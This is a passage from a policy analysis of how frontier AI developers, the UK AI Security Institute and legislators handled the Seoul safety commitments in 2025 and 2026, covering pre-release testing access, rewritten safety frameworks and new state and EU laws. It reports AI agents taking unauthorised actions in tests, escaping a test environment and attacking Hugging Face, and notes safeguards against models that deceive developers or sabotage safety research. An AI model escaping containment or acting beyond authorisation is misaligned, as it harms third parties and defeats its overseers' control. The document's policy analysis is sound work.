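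The government also wanted other things from Google. DSIT's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities and security* promises British researchers priority access to the company's AI tools for science. A week after the announcement, Kendall (2025), then the technology secretary, told a committee chair that a Google DeepMind researcher was on her panel of "AI Ambassadors". All this came five months after Clark's answers, so it can't explain them, but it would give a minister more reason to avoid a public quarrel with Google next time.

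### What AISI risks by criticising

AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, lists access before release and the disclosure of incidents among the things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee. The committee also pointed out that a company need not act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. A company could therefore release a model even if AISI had received it in good time and found it dangerous.

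The weakness became obvious in September 2026. Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners on 1 September, and the Financial Times reported that AISI had not been able to test it first, although comparable American organisations had. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI until launch. Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro, if true, contradicts that claim. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that Anthropic had not done this before, which is also doubtful because Politico reported in April 2024 that Anthropic had not yet given AISI any unreleased model.

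Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly. AISI partly explained it in a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, where AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. By 25 September it looked as though AISI would miss both companies' next models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026).

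Britain had no good argument based on the summit texts, because Anthropic could give Mythos 5.1 to American testers alone without breaching either the Bletchley statement or the Seoul commitments.

The government did not criticise Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that AISI continued "to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". But Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart, so a test in the United States would not fully replace a British one.

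The White House's request is a better explanation than revenge for Anthropic's decision to withhold the next version of Mythos from AISI, though companies could use access to punish criticism. In late July 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic withheld the model, AISI ran 122 tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers) and published an account of 19 actions that nobody had authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. An OpenAI model took the other two, and OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

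The July tests also show that AISI publishes embarrassing findings about how models behave, but it does not seem to have ever announced that a developer broke a promise. A technical finding is useful to a developer that wants to fix the fault, whereas an accusation of bad faith doesn't help the developer and might lead it to withhold its next model from AISI. A government could make the accusation instead, but the developer could retaliate against AISI just as easily.

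AISI's access had improved by October. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons on 12 October that the government had spent weeks working with the developers and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* said the testing had resumed after the Trump administration blocked it, which suggests that AISI had lost access for a time. Narayan named no model from Anthropic or OpenAI, which the White House had reportedly asked to hold back.

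### The British bill that did not come

A law could have given AISI a right to access the models. In January 2025 the government promised only to put AISI on a statutory footing, which would secure its existence but not necessarily give it the power to demand anything. Labour had also promised binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, and ControlAI used that promise in its campaign.

Ministers gradually became vaguer about both. In the Commons debate of December 2025 that PauseAI UK helped organise, the AI minister said the government's approach to AI laws was to "balance growth and safety" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025)). He also described plans for an "AI growth lab", in which businesses could try out products under modified regulations.

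In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament). Under that approach, a medical regulator would oversee AI in hospitals and a financial regulator would oversee it in banks. This is sensible for most products, but it does little about models that are dangerous before anyone buys them, which the Seoul commitments were meant to cover.

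The Lords debated an AI regulation bill on 4 June 2026, and one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). A month later Narayan told MPs that the government's approach might eventually include legislation.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and spread responsibility for technology across several departments (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Pressure for a law grew soon afterwards, when AI agents broke out of their tests and into other organisations' systems. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether the government still believed voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements.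 On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

Between those two interventions, the government turned down a proposed power to order an emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning model. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). That is a fair objection to a shutdown power but a weaker one to compulsory testing. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, though a developer might then skip the British market.

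In an October speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) sounded firmer and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when it created inspectors to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has more than a hundred technical experts but no law for them to enforce.

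The UK AI minister's concrete proposals were modest. The government would consider changing the cyber-security bill so that organisations identify and report AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told IT Pro that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even the reporting duty might fall on victims, such as hospitals and water companies, instead of developers (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*).

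The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went much further in November, calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the evidence behind these proposals. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each used different safety thresholds and judged for itself whether it had met them, which Commitments II and IV allow.

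Burnham answered some of this on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript of their exchange. Burnham set out four principles:

1. People must keep control of AI at every level.
2. Developers must be transparent about risks and report incidents quickly.
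3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, and might work inside the companies.
4. AI should be a force for good.

The second and third principles largely overlap with Commitments VII and VIII, but omit the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "if at all". Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that produced the November report, asked whether the companies would accept the principles. Burnham said he had been talking directly to the leading developers, and that some in the industry were themselves worried and wanted governments to intervene.

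The British prime minister presented the principles as the start of an international conversation. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In the meantime he "asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Developers could refuse this request for openness, as they could at Seoul two and a half years earlier.

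### South Korea and India

South Korea had more standing than Britain to follow up on the Seoul commitments. The two governments had announced them jointly, according to AGORA's copy, but two of the signatories, Naver and Samsung Electronics, are South Korean companies. Naver had met the Paris deadline, but Samsung had published only its document about on-device AI.

South Korea could therefore have asked Samsung whether it considered itself a frontier developer and, if so, when it would publish a framework for severe risks. METR's records list only published documents, so they can't show whether officials asked privately. South Korea has also passed an AI law, which gives it a way to deal with Samsung without relying on a summit pledge.

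India was in a weaker position because none of the twenty signatories is headquartered there. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India got developers to sign the two new commitments, on sharing anonymised usage data and on testing models in under-represented languages. A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint described them as broad commitments to study AI's impact and complained that "even these are voluntary".

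Both New Delhi commitments are reasonable. The language commitment could improve safety, because a model that refuses dangerous requests in English may answer them in a language its developer barely tested. But a developer could keep both commitments in full without reporting on its models in time or publishing the framework it had promised for Paris a year earlier.

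## Companies that rewrote their promises, 2025 to 2026

A signatory that has published a safety framework can still fall short of its commitments by changing what the framework requires. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model with weaker ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it could not make its models safe enough. Both companies reasoned that one developer's restraint does little good if the others carry on. Commitment IV has no exception for what rivals do, but the Seoul preamble lets signatories change their approaches if they publish their reasons. That probably covers the rewriting itself, but it would be a much weaker defence if a company then released a model whose risks it could not contain, as Anthropic's new policy can allow.

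### OpenAI's clause on its rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High model significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model opens an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

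The exception is in a short section on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must meet three conditions:

- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
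- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned only a rival that "releases" such a system, but the framework also applies if the rival has only developed one.

The reasoning makes sense for a single case. If anyone can already get help with a known pathogen from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's refusals protect fewer people, while legitimate biologists still have to put up with them. But a rival with almost no safeguards would set a very low minimum standard. Several developers could also each correctly claim to add only a little risk while together adding a lot.

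OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that judges whether safeguards are sufficient, routinely considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". None of the three conditions applies to that step, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards as sufficient without announcing it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the next day, along with complaints that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society at large. thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a need for wider solutions "does not get OpenAI off the hook". The Seoul commitments still allowed OpenAI to drop the category, since companies choose their own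 thresholds and OpenAI explained the removal.

### Anthropic's pledge and its replacement

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. A later version came very close to Commitment IV by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

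Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces it through the footnotes. When Anthropic signed at Seoul in May 2024, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI adopted a very similar clause six months later. Many people still thought Anthropic's pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

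Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. The policy now recommends that the whole industry have security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had previously presented as its own commitment. Anthropic says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

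Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations, but the label applies only to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The table compares the three texts' provisions for when a company cannot make such a model safe enough.

| Rivals' position | Commitment IV | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
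| All have strong safeguards | Do not develop or deploy | Do not release | Delay until its own are as good |
| All are clearly behind | Do not develop or deploy | Do not release | Delay while the lead lasts |
| Some are close and careless | Do not develop or deploy | May lower the requirements, on three conditions | May go ahead |

In the last case, Anthropic must publish its reasoning. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

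The new policy changed Anthropic's default. Under the old one, Anthropic started from strict requirements, and the 2024 exception let it relax them if it found that a rival was careless. Now it has to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack enough information to tell. Uncertainty about competitors is therefore now a reason to continue rather than hold back.

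Anthropic had made smaller changes before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter protections, it narrowed its security standard to no longer cover theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks the standard addressed. Both explanations are plausible, but each change eased a requirement just as it began to matter.

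### The argument about acting alone

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would no longer be able to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

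Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily show that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are released before the trials end. Governments had moved slowly, and the think tank RAND says the highest security standard Anthropic had considered is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

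Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to agree with it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They thought that if it had kept the pledge and used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that each model added little risk, even when that was untrue. They preferred an honest policy with more disclosure. The new Risk Reports are due every three to six months and also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if those models pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must explain in the reports why it decided to proceed.

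They also made a good case against the change. Because a pause would have required a sacrifice, it would have been a believable signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptable and justifies the release anyway won't have the same effect. They added that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it has. Anthropic itself wrote that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety of all leading developers.

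It is also hard to call the pledge unilateral because Anthropic's main American competitors made the same promise at Seoul on the same day. Commitment IV was already an attempt at collective restraint, but Anthropic's announcement did not mention it. Anthropic could fairly have complained that a joint promise is worth little when several signatories have not even published a framework, but it didn't. A signatory that thinks others have abandoned a joint promise could at least say so before abandoning it too.

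Anthropic also gave up the pledge before it had been tested. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen".

### Breach or permitted change

One argument for a breach is that Commitment IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds", and a limit that moves when a rival releases something is hardly pre-defined. The people who announced the promise also didn't describe it as conditional. The UK government's public summary included no exception for what rivals do, and Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the "commitments to halt their models", as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

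The companies can point out that the preamble allows for changes of approach. Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect. Governments also knew that these frameworks would change, because OpenAI (2023) had called its own "a living document" five months before the Seoul summit.

OpenAI could also cite in its defence the definitions at the end of the Seoul text, which let signatories base thresholds on "deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors". A rival's model without safeguards could be such a factor. On that reading, the threshold was always a limit on the risk OpenAI adds to the world, and its clause only makes this explicit. But Commitment II concerns risks "posed by a model or system", which more naturally means the model's own risks, whatever else is on the market.

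This defence is weaker for Anthropic, which no longer promises to stay within its limits. If the thresholds in its industry-wide recommendations count as its thresholds under the Seoul commitments, it has reserved the right to exceed them. If they don't, it is unclear what thresholds it has for intolerable risk, though Commitment II requires it to have them.

So Anthropic has to rely on the preamble, which lets signatories change their approaches to "meeting Outcomes 1, 2 and 3", but the text has no provision for changing the outcomes themselves. In AGORA's copy, Outcome 1 is that organisations "effectively identify, assess and manage risks" when developing and deploying their models. A company could therefore replace a pause with something that controls the risk equally well. It is hard to see how releasing a model with uncontained risks would meet that outcome, even if a competitor's model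 is worse.

On this reading, neither company broke Commitment IV just by publishing a new policy. OpenAI would come close to a breach if it used its clause to release a model above its original limit. Anthropic would be in breach if it released a model it judged too risky by its own standard and justified the release by pointing to its rivals.

Anthropic may already have breached its commitments with a less prominent change, when it removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the new version, and the announcement doesn't give one either. The preamble's one condition for changes is that companies publish their reasons, which Anthropic failed to meet unless it published them elsewhere.

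### OpenAI at its own limit

For Critical models, OpenAI's framework contained a stricter promise to "halt further development" until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyber-attacks.

OpenAI had already slowed model development after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and suspended much of the work on Astra. Some training and testing of Astra continued under tighter security. On a strict reading, OpenAI's framework required a complete halt until the company had written down a standard for Critical models, but OpenAI could reply that the security rules it imposed on Astra that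 month were such a standard.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It did not cite weaker safeguards at a rival, so it does not seem to have used the clause about them. By November, OpenAI was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

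These delays count against the strongest version of the argument about acting alone. OpenAI, a leading developer, stopped valuable work for weeks, at what it called "great cost", without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But a few weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause that Anthropic used to promise, and OpenAI had an embarrassing incident to answer for.

OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Two weeks before the designation, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In July, it had dissolved the team responsible for the framework (The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Anthropic had also chosen to revise its policy before its models reached the higher levels. Companies learn most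 about a threshold as they approach it, but keeping their promises also becomes harder at that point.

Both companies now use separate documents to describe how they meet their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its version in May and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### Who objected

Anthropic's change got attention well outside the specialist press, including from PC Gamer, a video-game magazine, which called the pause Anthropic's "defining safety promise". Google DeepMind's chief executive was more sympathetic to Anthropic's reasoning. Semafor reported that he and Anthropic's chief executive had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy Anthropic's weaker commitments without the extra disclosure. The Future of Life Institute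 later found that pause commitments had been weakened, but not all of these changes were copied from Anthropic, since OpenAI had introduced its clause long before Anthropic's rewrite.

In response to readers, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This adds no commitment, since any company is free to do so. A more useful change later that month gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows five versions in under five months, the latest being version 3.4, dated 8 July.

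It is unclear whether any summit host raised either change under the Seoul commitments with the company that made it. When Feryal Clark answered Parliament about all the signatories, less than three months after OpenAI's revision, she did not mention it. Officials may have raised it privately in AISI's talks with the developers, but they had no formal occasion to do so under the Seoul text, because a signatory can change its approach without anyone's agreement.

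## Legal duties that replaced some of the promises, 2025 to 2026

Parts of the Seoul commitments are now law in the EU, South Korea and California, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. The American laws set a date for safety reports, which the Seoul text did not. But unlike Commitment IV, they don't directly require a company to hold back a dangerous model. As of December 2026, no government appears to have fined a developer under any of these laws. California sued OpenAI in November, but under much older laws against deceptive business practices and public nuisance.

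### What became law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the law closest to the Seoul text. In its reasons for passing the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature wrote that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The legislature didn't name any company or mention the summits, but this was an unusually direct official statement that voluntary reporting had fallen short.

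SB 53 fills several gaps in the Seoul text:

- A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment.
- A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. This covers most of Commitment VIII, and a company can still report that no outsiders were involved.
- A company may black out trade secrets and dangerous details, as under Commitment VII, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.
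- A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul preamble also asked for reasons, but without a deadline.

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of Commitment IV. It requires a company to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but does not specify what result should stop deployment. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template.

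Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor should be able to see more than the company publishes, but will check whether the company followed its own framework, which may be weak.

| Law | Main duties | Who has them | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
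| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report on each new model | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
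| New York, RAISE Act | Safety plans, reports on models, incident reports within 72 hours | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2027 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly audit | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
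| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risks over a model's life, report to the ministry | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million when it amended its law (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Members of the public can't sue a developer for breaking the New York or Illinois law, and in California only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. Groups like PauseAI or The Midas Project can therefore complain about a violation but can't sue over it under these laws.

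The revenue threshold also probably exempts most of the six Seoul signatories that published no framework from SB 53's full duties. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model, but SB 53 has no penalty for failing to do so. The EU's duties have no revenue threshold, and the EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of California's computing threshold, so its rules are more likely to cover a company like Mistral.

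### How a company's own words become enforceable

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer, not the state, sets the limit on how dangerous a model may be. If it then releases a model over that limit, the Attorney General can sue it for failing to comply with its own framework.

This could matter in cases like xAI's announcement of a programming model that had failed the honesty limit in the company's own framework. Under the Seoul commitments, outsiders could only point out the contradiction. A large developer that did the same today with a model above the computing threshold could face a penalty of up to $1 million, and would have to argue in court that the number in its framework was not really a limit.

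SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company defines its thresholds, but doesn't require the thresholds to be strict or numerical. The drawback is that a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one. For example, xAI's framework states that the company "may" shut down a dangerous system, which is hard to violate.

A company can also still rewrite its promises. If OpenAI had added its clause on careless rivals after SB 53 took effect, it would only have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Under that deadline, a company might be able to loosen its rules just before a release and publish the change afterwards, though a court might not accept an unpublished rule as part of a framework that the law requires to be public.

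A company can keep its more ambitious promises outside the document that covers its legal duties, as OpenAI does with its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could argue that only the document on legal duties is its framework under SB 53, which would make the promises in the Preparedness Framework voluntary again. SB 53 would still forbid OpenAI from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

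### The European code and the companies that refused it

The EU AI Act sets binding general duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet them. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework, to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, and to go ahead only if the systemic risks are acceptable. This last commitment is the closest match to Commitment IV in any of the five regimes, although the company still sets the criteria for acceptable risk, as it did at Seoul.

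Eight Seoul signatories had signed the whole code by August 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By signing, Mistral agreed to give European officials a framework, although it still hadn't published the one it promised at Seoul. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show in some other way that it does.

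The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company that ignores its questions or gives misleading answers. Google took from April to August 2025 to tell reporters when AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the Commission would not have to wait that long for an answer. No fine or order against a developer under these powers appears to be public.

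### A model released 22 days before its safety report

None of these duties applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its model card 22 days later. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual turnover and no earlier violations of these laws did the same in 2027 with a new model above every computing threshold.

| Law | Is the late report a violation? | Who could act | Most it could cost |
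| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Yes | Attorney General | $1 million |
| New York | Almost certainly | Attorney General | $1 million |
| Illinois | Yes | Attorney General | $1 million |
| EU | Not by itself | European Commission | $1.5 billion if the company also broke its duties under the Act |
| South Korea | Not by itself | Ministry of Science and ICT | About $20,000 if it also ignored an order to correct a breach |

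**California** sets the clearest deadline, because SB 53 requires the report at deployment. The law also settles most of the argument about experimental releases. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that called its release experimental, as Google did, might try to rely on that exception, but it would struggle to persuade a court that evaluation was the main purpose of offering the model to hundreds of millions of people in a free app.

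A thin report would not help much either, because SB 53 requires a summary of the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. A card like Google's first one, which left out its results on dangerous capabilities, would still have been incomplete on day 22. The company might do better by arguing that the release was only an update. The law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but lets each large developer describe in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial enough.

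Illinois requires the transparency report before deployment, according to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315* (2026). New York also requires transparency reports (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*), and its deadline should be the same as California's because its law follows California's so closely. A repeat offence could cost up to $3 million in either state. These laws might eventually become stricter than California's in practice, because a new office in New York can write detailed rules under the act (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

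**The EU and South Korea** mainly regulate what a company tells officials. Neither requires it to publish a full safety report on the day of release. A company could publish its report 22 days after release without breaking the AI Act, provided it had assessed its model properly and given the European Commission the required information. A delay caused by unfinished tests would be much more serious, because the Act requires companies to evaluate their models and reduce the risks. In South Korea, the government would normally first order a company that had failed to assess its risks to correct this, and would fine it only if it disobeyed.

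For a company of this size, a $1 million fine is about ten minutes of turnover, while the EU's maximum is about eleven days. Even if all three states imposed their full penalty for a first violation, the total of $3 million would be 0.2% of the European maximum. The state fines alone are too small to deter such a company, which might accept paying $3 million to avoid losing sales during a three-week wait. That is less likely in practice because large companies usually have other reasons to avoid being caught breaking the law, including the effect on their customers and on their next dispute with the same Attorney General.

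The comparison reverses for small companies. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million could ruin a start-up, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

### The first allegation under SB 53

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) described it as the most capable model of its kind and treated it as High risk for cyber-attacks, a level that none of OpenAI's earlier launches had reached. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards in case a model deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and so had broken both its own framework and the law (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes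 watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with High cyber ability could also work on its own for long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on approximate ones.

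As Nolan reports, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but its timing is hard to defend. A company that waits until the release announcement to explain what its rule means can choose whichever meaning permits the release. OpenAI could have openly changed the framework beforehand, as SB 53 allows. SB 53's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework, so an honest misreading might reduce OpenAI's penalty without excusing a violation.

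Under the Seoul commitments, nobody had the authority to settle a disagreement like this. Now a court could, but only if the Attorney General brought a case. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by December 2026.

SB 53 may be strengthened or overridden. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He cannot repeal state laws himself, but Congress could override them, including SB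 53.

### Broken promises as deception

American law covered some broken promises long before AI developers wrote safety frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. If a company falsely tells the public that its product has a certain protection, the statement can be illegal even if no law required the protection.

Broken promises can lead to legal obligations, as they did for Facebook, now Meta. In 2011 the FTC accused it of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine, but agreed to an order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside audits for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken that order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

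On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's own version of this law. The suit concerns the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing "to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

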